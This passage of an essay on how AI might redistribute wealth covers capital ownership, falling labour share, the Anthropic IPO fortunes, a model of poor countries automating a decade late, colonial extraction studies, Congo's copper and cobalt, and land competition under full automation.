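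In Millidge's example, existing owners lose 1% of their share to newcomers each time the economy renews itself, which leaves them with about half their original share after 69 rounds. If they lose half each time, which he considers closer to experience, they have less than 1% of it left after seven. They might still be much richer than before, since the whole economy would have grown enormously.

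But the aristocrats lost their position to other people. AI systems could accumulate fortunes only if the law let them own property or they gained control of it in some other way. Otherwise the newcomers would be human founders and investors, and Millidge's argument would count against Trammell and Patel's permanent ruling class instead of against human ownership. Millidge sees little commercial reason to build AI that works for itself. He still recommends preventing it, because he thinks it could arise by mistake or as AI is gradually given more freedom to act.

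Mowshowitz thinks that Trammell and Patel's world would not last. They assume, mostly without saying so, that people survive, that they can manage investments made by minds far beyond their own, and that everyone keeps respecting property rights however unequal holdings become. If AI systems are allowed to own property, he expects them to end up with nearly all of it. If they are not, he thinks the economy would have trouble functioning. Thompson also finds it implausible that AI this capable would still be under human control and subject to today's property law. He would expect ideas about property rights to change considerably if the world moved towards such abundance.

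Obedient AI would not take its owner's shares, but a government with obedient AI could, and owners who contributed nothing to production would be in a weak position to resist. A society of permanently rich owners and powerless citizens therefore looks less stable than Trammell and Patel suggest. To keep their wealth, the owners would also have to control the state.

### Pay and jobs in 2026

Labour's share of income in the United States is at a record low. International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. At that rate, 2026 would be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929. Broader measures that also count some self-employment income put labour's share closer to 60%.

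AI cannot explain most of the decline, because by the narrower measure labour's share had already fallen from about 58% in 1970 to about 53% by 2019. Economists have blamed foreign competition, weaker unions and the growth of a few very profitable companies. The latest fall fits Trammell and Patel's prediction, but it is far too small to show that capital has begun to replace labour throughout the economy.

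The evidence on young workers is mixed. Stanford's *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but it could not detect a fall in the total number employed (*Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market*, 2026). Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring much (reported by Head Topics in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, 2026). Hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs that AI hardly affects, which suggests that a weak economy explains at least some of the decline.

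### The fortunes made at Anthropic

Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026 shows how quickly AI can create a class of owners. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, reports from the company's filing that employees had about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average of $2.91, plus other awards covering over 1.1 billion shares. At the 19 November closing price of $97.17 a share, these were worth more than $270 billion. That would average roughly $50 million for each of Anthropic's approximately 5,300 employees if current staff held all of it.

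That does not include the seven founders. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*, reports that each owns between 237 and 241 million shares. Together, their shares were worth about $163 billion at the first day's close and $142 billion the next afternoon, when the price had dropped to about $85. They have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, but the pledges are not legally binding.

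Staff and founders together therefore held about $433 billion. Only about $65 billion of that came from the rise between the $83 offering price and the first day's close. A headline in *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A* (Fore, 2026) wrongly describes $430 billion, the value of everything staff and founders held, as an overnight gain by staff.

Steven Rattner, a financier who once advised President Obama, compared the total with the combined wealth of the poorest third of American households. Herbst reports that those 45 million families had $432 billion. Cooke (2026), in *Why Anthropic’s ‘45 Million Families’ Wealth Stat Misleads*, objects that one could make a similar comparison with anyone whose net worth isn't negative. He has a point, because some families' debts cancel out other families' savings, and a child with ten dollars is richer than millions of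 indebted households combined. But the 45 million families together had positive wealth, an average of about $9,600 per family, and it is still striking that so few people matched their combined wealth.

The sale also supports Trammell and Patel's claim about private companies. In March 2025, investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion. Twenty months later, at the end of its first day on the stock market, it was worth $1.27 trillion, about twenty times as much. The public couldn't buy its shares directly during that time, although anyone with shares in Amazon or Google owned a little of it indirectly. Those two companies' stakes were worth about $316 billion, more than twice the founders' holdings.

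Most of Anthropic's new millionaires, however, became owners of capital through their work. The company gave them shares because it had to compete for their skills. If AI takes over the research, the company will have no reason to pay the next generation of researchers the same way.

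## Poor countries that automate years after rich ones

Poor countries could fall far behind in the transition even if nobody tried to hold them back. In 1800, income per person was about five times as high in Britain as in Mali. It is now about 25 times as high, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026). The figure for 1800 is rough because it relies on estimates for West Africa as a whole. The gap grew this much even though Britain's income per person grew, on average, only about 0.7 percentage points a year faster than Mali's.

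Industrial technology reached Mali late, and its use there is still limited. A railway reached Bamako, the capital, in 1904, under French colonial rule, about eighty years after the first public steam railway opened in England. Mali never built much of a network, its passenger trains stopped in 2018 and didn't run again for five years, and only about half of Malians have electricity. If AI speeds up growth in rich countries, poor ones may again get the new technology late and make little use of it.

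### How past technologies reached poor countries

Getting a technology late and using little of it are separate problems. Comin and Mestieri (2017) measured both in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, which covers 25 technologies, from spinning machines to the internet, in 139 countries. For each technology, they traced how much of it a country used over time, allowing for the country's income. Late arrival shifts this curve to the right, while light use shifts it down, and it can stay down long after the technology arrives.

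On average, a technology took 42 years from its invention to reach a country. This lag fell from 130 years for spinning machines to six for the internet, and it fell faster in poor countries than in rich ones. But the gap in how intensively countries use a technology is wider for newer inventions. Non-Western countries use a technology about 47% as intensively as Western ones on average, and the fitted trend falls from about 55% for a technology invented in 1820 to about 24% for one invented in 1983.

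These patterns explain much of why the world became so unequal. Western income per person was 1.9 times the non-Western level in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000, so the ratio grew 3.9-fold. In Comin and Mestieri's model, differences in when technologies arrived and how much they were used would alone have made it grow 2.9-fold. Late arrival explains much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and light use explains the divergence in the twentieth. The paper doesn't address why poor countries used new technology less. It also excludes about a third of its estimates as implausible or imprecise, though the two trends held under several changes of method.

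### A model of late automation

Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly known as Open Philanthropy, published a model in August 2026 of how AI could repeat this history. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, sets out the mathematics. The model treats an economy as a long list of tasks, such as driving a truck or filing taxes, each of which either a machine or a person can do. Output is

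*Y* = (*K*/*f*)^*f* × (*L*/(1 − *f*))^(1 − *f*)

Capital, *K*, is spread across the share *f* of tasks that machines do, and the *L* workers are spread across the rest. Every task is necessary, so people become a bottleneck as machines multiply. Ten times as much capital raises output only about 2.2-fold if machines do a third of the tasks, but about eightfold if they do nine-tenths. An economy that uses part of its output to build machines therefore grows faster as *f* rises.

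In the model, *f* rises along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as only the hardest tasks remain. Poor countries follow the same curve *D* years later. While growth is speeding up, this fixed delay widens the income gap. Coefficient Giving compares this to two cyclists riding thirty seconds apart, who are separated by more distance when they speed up downhill. Davidson used similar arithmetic to show how one country might outgrow the rest, but his scenario, unlike this one, required the leader to block the spread of technology.

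### Why poor countries would automate later

Coefficient Giving gives four reasons to expect poor countries to automate later than rich ones. One is that AI is better at office work than at physical work. Banking, law and software make up much of the American economy, while Mali depends more on farming and mining.

Another reason for the delay is that automating physical work requires expensive machines. Poor countries have less money to buy them and pay higher interest when they borrow. Their interest rates could rise further if investors moved their savings to rich countries to profit from the AI boom.

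Machines also need reliable electricity, internet connections and managers who can reorganise a firm around them. A Chinese car factory that already has many robots can easily add another, but Zambia would first have to build the factory.

The last reason is low wages. A robot that did one person's job for $50,000 a year, including power and repairs, would save money in Seattle, where the worker costs $65,000, but not in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, where the worker costs $2,000.

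The model converts these disadvantages into years with a simple rule:

*D* = *h* × log₂(*R*)

Here *h* is the number of years machine costs take to halve, and *R* is the cost of machines relative to labour in the poor country, divided by the same ratio in the rich one. If costs halve every three years and *R* is 10, they must halve about 3.3 times, so the lag is about ten years. Employers care about the cost of a finished job, so *R* depends on productivity as well as wages. Wages alone would put *R* for Lilongwe at about 32 and the lag at 15 years, but if a worker there gets a third as much done in a year as one in the rich country, *R* falls to about 11 and the lag to roughly ten years. The rule leaves out the difference between office and physical work because that changes the mix of tasks in an economy rather than the cost of each task.

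Nobody has measured *R* for AI, so Latham-Proença relies mainly on history. In Comin and Mestieri's data, slow adopters got the internet and personal computers about six years later than fast ones, and mobile phones about eight years later. Latham-Proença adds a few years to account for light use, for a total of ten years.

### What a ten-year lag would cost

In the model's central case, rich countries and China automate everything over 15 years, and their growth rises from 2% to 18% a year. The other 5.4 billion people live in low- and middle-income countries and start with an average income of $4,200. They get the same boost ten years later. By year 25 their incomes are about a fifth of what they would have been without the lag.

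Most of these people would still be much richer than they are today if their countries shared the gains at home. In the model, average income in poor countries rises about fivefold, to roughly $22,000, compared with about $108,000 without the lag. Income in the leading countries rises about 23-fold. The poor countries' share of world output falls from about a fifth to about 6% if populations don't change. If Britain and Mali followed these averages, Britain's income per person would go from 25 times Mali's to about 110 times.

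Cutting the lag from ten years to nine would be worth about $42.6 trillion to the poor countries, after discounting future income by 4% a year. This is more than a third of the world's current annual output. Removing the lag altogether would be worth about $1.25 quadrillion. Latham-Proença, who makes grants to speed up growth in poor countries, calls the central number "too fragile for a literal bet".

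If machine costs in the model fell three times as fast, the leading countries would automate in five years instead of fifteen, but the lag would also shrink to a third, or about 3.3 years. With the same 18% growth at the end, the final gap would be 1.7-fold instead of fivefold. The model therefore gives little support to the fear that poor countries would fall furthest behind in a very fast transition. But this assumes that every cause of the delay would shrink by the same proportion. Cheaper robots might not help a government build power stations three times as fast or end a civil war.

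### How much depends on very fast growth

In the model, the final gap depends only on *B*, the amount AI adds to yearly growth, and *D*, the lag in years. Without the lag, incomes in poor countries would be *e*^(*B* × *D*) times as high. In the central case *B* is 0.16 and *D* is 10, which gives 4.95. The table shows the same calculation for other lags and growth rates.

| Yearly growth in leading countries after automation | 5-year lag | 10-year lag | 20-year lag |
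|---|---|---|---|
| 18% (machines take over all human tasks) | 2.23 | 4.95 | 24.5 |
| 12.1% (three-quarters of human tasks) | 1.66 | 2.74 | 7.51 |
| 7.7% (half of human tasks) | 1.33 | 1.77 | 3.12 |
| 5% | 1.16 | 1.35 | 1.82 |
| 2.5% | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.11 |

Most economists' forecasts fall near the bottom of the range. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 2% to American output over ten years, according to Potlogea and Ho. Coefficient Giving reports that AI experts forecast growth of only about 5% in 2050, even when they assume rapid progress in AI. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents three scenarios, the modest one having AI add less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030.

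The 18% growth figure comes from a 2024 paper that Anton Korinek also co-wrote. In its numerical example, a dollar's worth of machines produces 50 cents of output a year, a tenth of all machines wear out each year, and people invest 56% of everything they produce. Growth is then 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.10, or 18%. The world now invests only about a quarter of its output. At that rate, growth would be 0.25 × 0.5 − 0.10, or 2.5%, even with every task automated. People would probably invest far more if machines could do all the work, because the returns would be so high. But full automation alone doesn't guarantee very fast growth. Without such growth, a ten-year lag would cost poor countries a few per cent of their income instead of four-fifths.

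### Countries that never finish automating

The model is too optimistic in another respect, because it assumes that Mali will eventually automate as much as the United States and get the same boost to growth. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft of Coefficient Giving's post, objected that many countries never completed the earlier industrial revolutions. Electricity, for example, still doesn't reach everyone more than a century after it reached London and New York.

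Comin and Mestieri's results support Andersen. Light use has lasted for generations, so adding a few years to the lag represents it poorly. Latham-Proença accepts that a lasting shortfall would lower the level of automation a poor country finally reaches, and that no value of *D* can reproduce this. If poor countries stopped after automating three-quarters of their human tasks, they would grow at about 12% a year while the leaders grew at 18%. The gap would then double about every twelve years for as long as those growth rates lasted.

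Poor countries may also lose their usual way of catching up. They can grow quickly by copying existing technology, and because their first good roads and factories add more to output than additional ones do in a rich country, though this growth isn't guaranteed. Between 2016 and 2024, income per person grew by about 5.3% a year in China and 1.9% in the United States, a difference that would halve the ratio of US to Chinese income in about twenty years if it continued. In sub-Saharan Africa, income per person fell by 0.3% a year.

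Most countries that caught up began by exporting goods made by low-wage workers and reinvesting the profits. Robots would remove the advantage of low wages. If a machine in Guangdong could sew a shirt for less than a worker in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia's garment industry would have little to offer foreign buyers.

AI might supply some of the expertise that poor countries lack. A Nigerian chemical plant that can't find enough chemical engineers could consult an AI system instead, although the plant would still need steady electricity and financing. Africans took up digital payments faster than Americans did, partly because the payments required little more than a phone. AI medical advice, tutoring and translation could spread the same way. These services might save many lives but do little to automate farms and factories.

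### If robots come late

The model's central case assumes that robots become able to do nearly all physical work. Coefficient Giving concedes that late automation would matter much less if AI took over office work but robots stayed clumsy for another twenty years. In the model, the tasks that people still do keep their share of total income however cheap the other tasks become, so if offices became vastly more productive, the world would spend much more on physical work. Poor countries have many young people who could do this work, and could specialise in the kinds that produce exports.

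Not every poor country would gain. The Philippines has well over a million people in call centres and back offices, the jobs AI would take first. A builder in Mali can't export a house to Paris, so would benefit directly only if France let more foreign builders in. The gains would last only until the robots improved. A country that spent those years building ports, power stations and factories would be in a much better position by then.

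### Access to AI and productive use in 2026

*The Next Great Divergence*, a December 2025 report from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) whose principal author is Michael Muthukrishna of the London School of Economics, warns that AI could reverse about fifty years in which many poorer countries narrowed the gap with rich ones. This warning doesn't depend on explosive growth. UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) estimates that AI could add about two percentage points to yearly growth in Asia and the Pacific. By the formula above, a country that got this boost ten years late would end up about 18% poorer than if it had got it immediately.

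*The Next Great Divergence* (Schellekens, 2025), a set of slides about the report, divides the danger into a capability gap and a vulnerability gap. Poor countries may miss the benefits of AI because they lack skills and computing power, and they may suffer more from its harms because they can't afford to retrain people who lose their jobs. The region the slides cover has more than half of the world's AI users, but only one in four of its city dwellers and fewer than one in five of its rural residents can use the basic functions of a spreadsheet.

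The best international figures on AI use come from Microsoft. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which starts from anonymous data on Microsoft's software and adjusts for people who use other devices. The table gives the share of working-age people who used a generative AI product. The 2025 figures come from Microsoft (2026), the first-quarter 2026 figures from Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026), and the latest from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The Global North consists mainly of rich countries and the Global South mainly of poorer ones.

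| Period | Global North | Global South | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The difference in percentage points has grown, which Microsoft describes as a widening divide, but use has grown at about the same percentage rate in both groups. The lag also seems short. If use in the North grew at the same pace before 2025, it passed 16.2% around the end of 2023, which puts the South about two and a half years behind.

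However, these figures measure access, so someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts as much as a firm that has handed its accounts to AI. In the first quarter of 2026, 70.1% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used AI, compared with 31.3% in the United States, but the Emirates had surely not automated twice as much of its economy as the United States had. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) adds that the estimates are less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China, where Microsoft has less data.

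Averages for the South also hide how many people have no access at all. According to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, nearly four billion people lack the electricity, internet connection or computing they need to use AI, and fewer than 10% of people use it in some of the poorest countries. Language is a further obstacle. Even after allowing for income and internet access, people use AI less in countries such as Malawi and Laos, whose main languages make up little of the text used to train models.

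Industrial robots are a better guide to productive use, and the gap in robots is much wider. Cristian Alonso and colleagues found in 2020 that a country with 1% higher wages tends to have about 1.5% to 3% more robots per worker. If that relationship holds at all wage levels, a country with a tenth of another's wages would have between a thirtieth and a thousandth as many robots per worker. The contrast with chatbots, where the ratio is 1.8, suggests that people in poor countries could have AI on their phones long before it does much of their countries' work.

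### Four futures after the gap opens

The model stops at year 25, when poor countries have received the whole boost and the gap is no longer widening. Coefficient Giving describes four things that could happen next. If growth plateaus, all countries keep growing at the same high rate and the fivefold gap remains. If the boost fades, growth slows in the leading countries first, and the others close the gap as they finish their own boom. If growth keeps accelerating everywhere, the gap keeps widening. Poor countries could also catch up by growing faster than the leaders while growth is still high everywhere.

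The best outcome would be for poor countries to catch up with rich ones, but that would be hard. To close a fivefold gap in twenty years, poor countries would have to grow eight percentage points faster than the leaders, or about 26% a year if the leaders grew at 18%. Coefficient Giving argues that this would be plausible only if growth then came mainly from ideas, which anyone can copy for free. If it came from machines, poor countries would still have to pay for them.

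The plateau can't be permanent. An economy that grew at 18% a year would be a thousand times as large after 38 years and about 65 million times as large after a century, and it would eventually run out of energy or materials. Once growth slowed, the gap from a simple ten-year delay would close by itself. Because of the delay, people would have died of diseases that rich countries could already cure, but their grandchildren might live about as well as anyone else.

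The gap could last much longer if poor countries never finished automating, or if the leaders used their head start to take things that nobody could later win back. MacAskill and Moorhouse give space, the high seas and sites for power stations as examples. A country that automated ten years late could copy every machine the leaders had built, but the leaders might already own the best places to put them. Coefficient Giving quotes Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the organisation, on the possibility that whoever is in power could stay there "for billions of years". It also considers a happier outcome of accelerating growth, in which everything becomes so abundant that differences in income stop mattering. People who owned no machines would depend on the owners' willingness to share that abundance.

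## Taking labour, land and minerals from those left behind

In Coefficient Giving's model, poor countries fall behind the leaders but still grow richer. The leaders might also practise extraction, which means taking labour, land, minerals, energy or data from people who receive little in return. This could leave those people poorer than if the transition had never happened. Colonial rulers did this on a huge scale, and economists have measured how the places those rulers exploited are doing today.

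### Forced labour in Peru and the Congo

In 1573 the Spanish government in Peru and Bolivia set up a forced labour system called the mita. More than 200 indigenous communities had to keep a seventh of their adult men at work in the silver mines of Potosí or the mercury mines of Huancavelica. Some had to travel 1,000 kilometres to get there. The system lasted until 1812. In *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, Dell (2010) asked whether it still affects people in the region.

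The communities that supplied miners might have been poorer from the start. Dell therefore used a regression discontinuity design, which compares places just inside a boundary with places just outside it. She chose a stretch of the mita boundary in southern Peru where altitude, ethnicity and the taxes Spain set in 1572 were much the same on both sides. In 2001, households inside consumed about 25% less than households outside. In 2005, the share of children with stunted growth was about six percentage points higher inside. The stunting finding is firmer because it comes from over 100,000 children, while the consumption data covered fewer than 1,500 households. In the most flexible version of the analysis, the consumption gap could be due to chance.

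Dell traces the damage largely to land and roads. Spain discouraged large estates inside the boundary because they would have competed with the mines for workers. After the mita ended, Peru's government abolished communal landholding there without giving peasants titles they could enforce, and many lost their land. Outside the boundary, powerful landowners kept their estates and lobbied for roads, which small farmers still use. Migration may also explain some of the gap, since people fled the mita and the most capable may have been the most likely to leave.

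Extraction in the Congo was much briefer and even more violent. From 1885 to 1908 the Congo Free State was the personal colony of King Leopold II of Belgium. In 1892 he gave two companies, in which he held a majority stake, the sole right to collect rubber in parts of the north. Each man had to deliver about four kilograms of dried rubber every two weeks, which took ten of the fourteen days in one area. Armed guards whipped, imprisoned or killed people who fell short, and the companies replaced chiefs who resisted. The companies left in 1906, when the wild rubber had nearly run out.

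Lowes and Montero (2021), in *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule*, applied the same method to the companies' boundaries, which followed river basins that Europeans had barely explored. People just inside the boundaries now have about 1.4 fewer years of schooling than people just outside, in a region where the average is about five. They are also about 26% less wealthy, judging by what their households own. Lowes and Montero also interviewed 520 people in a town on one of the boundaries. Village chiefs inside the boundary were 35 percentage points less likely to have been elected, and they did less to maintain roads and schools. People from those villages trusted others more and were more willing to share money, perhaps because their families had learned not to rely on chiefs.

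Leopold also ruled the villages outside the boundaries, so these figures measure only the additional harm the companies did. Historians estimate that about ten million people, half the Congo's population, died between 1880 and 1920.

### Sugar factories in Java

Dutch rule in Java had a different legacy. From the early 1830s to the 1870s, the Dutch forced peasants to grow sugar cane, and at its peak the system supplied over a third of the Dutch government's revenue. Dell and Olken (2020), in *The Development Effects of the Extractive Colonial Economy*, compared the areas around the 94 sugar factories the Dutch built with 1,000 alternative layouts that would have suited the rivers and farmland equally well. People living within a few kilometres of an old factory now consume about 10% more than people more than 10 kilometres away. They also have better roads and more schooling, even where no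 factory operates today. Villages that had to grow the cane are better educated than their neighbours and no poorer.

Raw cane is heavy and spoils quickly, so the Dutch had to process it nearby and build roads and railways to carry the sugar to port. Other food businesses grew up around the factories, and the Javanese could use all this after independence. By contrast, rubber from the Congo needed only cutting and drying before export, and Peru's conscripts worked at distant mines. Dell and Olken stress that the system probably did great harm to the people it coerced. Their study compares parts of one colony with each other, so it can't show how Java would have fared without the Dutch.

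What the colonisers needed to build therefore seems to matter a great deal for later generations. An automated mine would need power and a railway, and local people might benefit from both. But it would need hardly any local workers, so its owners would have little reason to pay for schools.

### What Britain gained from overseas land

Extraction can ruin its victims even if it isn't why the leaders became rich. Pomeranz argued in *The Great Divergence* (2000) that it was an important part of why Britain did. He thought Britain and the Yangzi Delta, the richest part of China, faced similar shortages of land for food, fibre and fuel. Britain escaped because it had accessible coal and could import cotton, sugar and timber from the Americas, where enslaved people grew much of the cotton and sugar.

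Pomeranz measured this relief in "ghost acres", the extra land Britain would have needed to replace these goods at home. The Victorian Web gives his figures for around 1830 as 23 million acres for cotton, 2 million for sugar, 1 million for timber and 15 million for coal. Britain's own fields and pastures covered about 42 million acres.

The figure for cotton is so large because Pomeranz counted the pasture that sheep would have needed to produce wool instead, and wool takes about twenty times as much land per ton. Theodoridis, Warde and Kander (2018), in *Trade and overcoming land constraints in British industrialization*, counted the land that growers actually used, and included exports as well as imports. By their estimate, British coal output in about 1832 was equivalent to 90 to 127 million acres of woodland, several times the contribution of cotton, sugar and timber even on Pomeranz's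 figures. Britain was still a net importer of land in this sense in 1832, but by 1849 the coal that went into its exports had made it a net exporter. Their calculation leaves out labour, so it doesn't show whether the trade was fair.

Trade as a whole became vital to Britain only gradually. *The Growing Dependence of Britain on Trade during the Industrial Revolution* (Clark, O'Rourke and Taylor, 2014) uses a model of the world economy to estimate that losing foreign trade would have lowered British living standards by only 3 or 4% in the 1760s, but by 25 to 30% in the 1850s. The model takes British inventions as given, so it can't show whether overseas markets encouraged them. *Slavery and the British Industrial Revolution* (Heblich, Redding and Voth) found a more direct gain from slavery wealth, which raised Britain's total income by about as much as a decade of economic growth, and local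 income by more than 40% in the places most involved.

In a later preface to his book, Pomeranz calls it a "possibility, not certainty" that growth would have faltered without coal and American imports. Britain could probably have begun to industrialise without its colonies, but it would have been poorer by the 1850s. Similarly, countries that lead in AI may not need anyone else's land or minerals to get ahead, but they may still want a great deal of both afterwards.

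### Copper and cobalt from the Congo

Trade between rich and poor countries can be very unequal and still leave both better off. It is harder to defend when people can't refuse the deal, or when it harms people who never agreed to it. AI's supply chain in the Democratic Republic of Congo includes both kinds of trade.

Congo mines about three-quarters of the world's cobalt, but most of it goes into batteries for phones and electric cars, so AI accounts for little of the demand. AI data centres use more copper than cobalt, and Congo is the second-largest copper producer. The clearest abuses are in small, informal mines. Amnesty International reported in 2016 that children were working up to twelve hours a day at cobalt mines for one or two dollars. United Nations experts reported in 2024 that the M23 rebel group in eastern Congo was making about $800,000 a month by taxing coltan, the ore of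 a metal used in phones and servers.

Congo's income from its large mines depends on bargaining. Chinese companies dominate the industry, according to Reuters' *Congo copper exports hit record levels* (2026), though the share of Congo's copper going to the United States and Europe has doubled since 2025. Congo exported 1.72 million tonnes of copper in the first half of 2026, worth about $23 billion at around $6 a pound. Its basic copper royalty of 3.5% would come to about $800 million, or roughly $7 for each Congolese. Taxes on profits and the state's own shares in mines bring in more.

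Some deals have given Congo very little. In 2008 Chinese companies agreed to build infrastructure in exchange for copper and cobalt. Congo's state auditors calculated in 2023 that the companies had gained nearly $10 billion and had spent $822 million on infrastructure. China's embassy rejected those figures. In 2024 the two sides agreed to raise the infrastructure spending to as much as $7 billion. Chile has bargained harder over its lithium. Under a partnership that began in December 2025, Chile's government expects to receive about 70% of the operating profit on new production until 2030 and about 85% from 2031.

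Congo's government is now using its control of the cobalt market. It suspended exports in February 2025 and later replaced the suspension with quotas. *Congo's Cobalt Quotas Push Miners Toward Copper* (Ncube, 2026) puts the annual limit at 96,600 tonnes, less than half of what the country produced in 2024. Congo needs the price to rise about 2.3-fold to earn as much as it would from exporting all of its 2024 output, and by the end of 2025 the price had more than doubled. An opinion piece in allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026) takes this increase as proof that Congo can move the world market. Reuters' *Congo withdraws unused cobalt export quotas* (2026) reported that the regulator has also started to give companies' unused quotas to a state-controlled body.

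The government also wants more minerals processed in Congo. An order of 29 June bans exports of copper and cobalt concentrates, which are partly processed ores, according to Reuters' *Congo bans exports of copper, cobalt concentrates* (2026). Analysts quoted in Bulbulia's *No material impact anticipated for copper, cobalt market from DRC policy shift* (2026) expect little effect on world markets. The effect on Congo could be larger, since local processing seems to have helped Java. Indonesia banned exports of raw nickel ore in 2020 and built a huge refining industry, but Chinese companies control about three-quarters of it.

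The sums that reach the public are still small. In November the mines minister told senators that extending royalties to 16 more minerals would raise $13 million a month (Mann, 2026, *Congo Widens Mining Royalty to 16 Minerals*). That is about $1.40 a year for each Congolese.

### Data workers and data centres

AI companies also pay people to label examples and judge a model's answers. In 2021 and 2022, Kenyans working for the outsourcing company Sama labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could teach its models to avoid them. *Time* magazine found that they took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52. Several workers described lasting distress and said they had received too little counselling. Their accounts are better evidence of harm than their pay, which was near the local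 minimum and doesn't show that anyone was worse off for taking the job.

Much of the money has since moved to people with professional skills. Mercor, an American company that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to train AI, said in October 2025 that it paid them over $85 an hour on average. Remotasks, a large platform for simpler tasks, left Kenya in 2024 with little warning. Workers there lost their income because the company no longer wanted their labour. Complaints about losing work this way may become more common than complaints about low pay.

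Data centres compete with their neighbours for electricity. They used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and the International Energy Agency expected in 2025 that their share would roughly double by 2030. In Ireland, the share was already 22%. PJM, which runs the power grid for about 65 million people in the eastern United States, pays power stations to be available when needed. Its independent monitor calculated that existing and planned data centres had added $9.3 billion to these payments for the year beginning in June 2025, or about $140 per person served. Ordinary customers pay part of this even if they never use AI.

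Water shortages are more local. During a severe drought in 2023, Uruguayans protested against a planned Google data centre that would have used 7.6 million litres of water a day, as much as 55,000 people use at home. Google later chose to cool it with air. Some places benefit greatly from data centres. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster, gets more than a third of its general budget from taxing them.

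Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. On average, the experts gave a more than 10% chance that AI would cause catastrophic environmental harm within five years, even if governments and companies took practical steps to prevent it. But the survey's examples of a catastrophe included a financial loss of $100 billion, which is less than 0.1% of the world's annual output.

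### When the leaders want land but not labour

People who work in a mine or a data-labelling office can at least strike or quit. Under full automation, the leaders would not need anyone's labour but would still want land, energy and minerals.

Economists often answer fears about unemployment with the principle of comparative advantage, by which two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose a machine can earn $1,000 an hour designing drugs or can clean ten rooms an hour, while a person can clean one. Using the machine as a cleaner costs its owner $100 a room in lost earnings from drug design, so the owner would gain by paying a person any amount less than $100 to clean a room. The economist Noah Smith argued along these lines in 2024 that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better than they are at everything.

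The high wage depends on machines being scarce. If the owner can rent another machine for $2 an hour, that machine will clean rooms for 20 cents each, and nobody will pay a person more than 20 cents an hour. The person still has a comparative advantage in cleaning and can still find work, but comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a wage that anybody can live on.

The things people need may also become more expensive. For example, a person might earn $1,000 a year and need 0.2 hectares of land for food. If land rents for $300 a hectare each year, this costs them $60. If the owners of solar farms and data centres will pay $10,000 a hectare, the same land costs $2,000, twice the person's income. They can then no longer afford to eat, even though they work as well as before and nobody has used force or broken a contract.

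This happened to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. A horse could still pull a plough, but tractors did the work so cheaply that a horse was no longer worth the land needed to feed it.

Mild competition for land has already begun. American cropland rented for about $400 a hectare on average in 2025, and solar companies commonly offer $1,200 to $5,000. But a worldwide shortage would require enormous growth in electricity use. A hectare of solar panels produces about 1,000 megawatt-hours a year, so 31 million hectares, roughly the area of Poland, could supply all the electricity the world now uses. Electricity use would have to grow about fiftyfold before the panels covered an area equal to the world's 1.6 billion or so hectares of cropland. That would take over 130 years at 3% growth, but about 24 years at the 18% in Coefficient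 Giving's central case. Deserts could hold many of the panels, so food prices might not rise much until later.

### Property rights, transfers and space

Rising rents make landowners richer. If the person in the example owned the 0.2 hectares, they could keep farming it no matter how much anyone else would pay for it. If they owned a whole hectare, they could rent out most of it and live on $8,000 a year. Secure property rights would therefore protect many poor farmers and make some of them rich.

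This doesn't help people who rent their homes or fields, including most people in large cities. Even farmers who have worked the same land for generations may have no document proving it is theirs. The World Bank estimated in 2013 that only about a tenth of Africa's rural land was registered. As in Peru, peasants can lose land when nobody will enforce their claims. The temptation to take it would be much greater at $10,000 a hectare than at $300, and a government that no longer depended on its people's work or taxes might have little reason to take their side.

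Transfers would be affordable. Suppose a billion people each earned $1,000 a year and needed $2,000 for land and $1,000 for everything else. Giving each of them the missing $2,000 would cost $2 trillion a year, which is less than 2% of the world's output today and would be a far smaller share of the output of an economy rich enough to pay such rents. But the recipients would have nothing to bargain with if the payments stopped.

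Resources beyond Earth could eventually ease the competition. If machines could get nearly all their energy and metals in space, their owners would give up very little by leaving the Earth's farmland to people. The first factories and launch sites would have to be on Earth, however, so demand for its land and energy would probably rise before it fell. People without land would be in most danger while machines needed more land than the empty deserts could provide and industry in space was still small.

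## Proposals for sharing the gains

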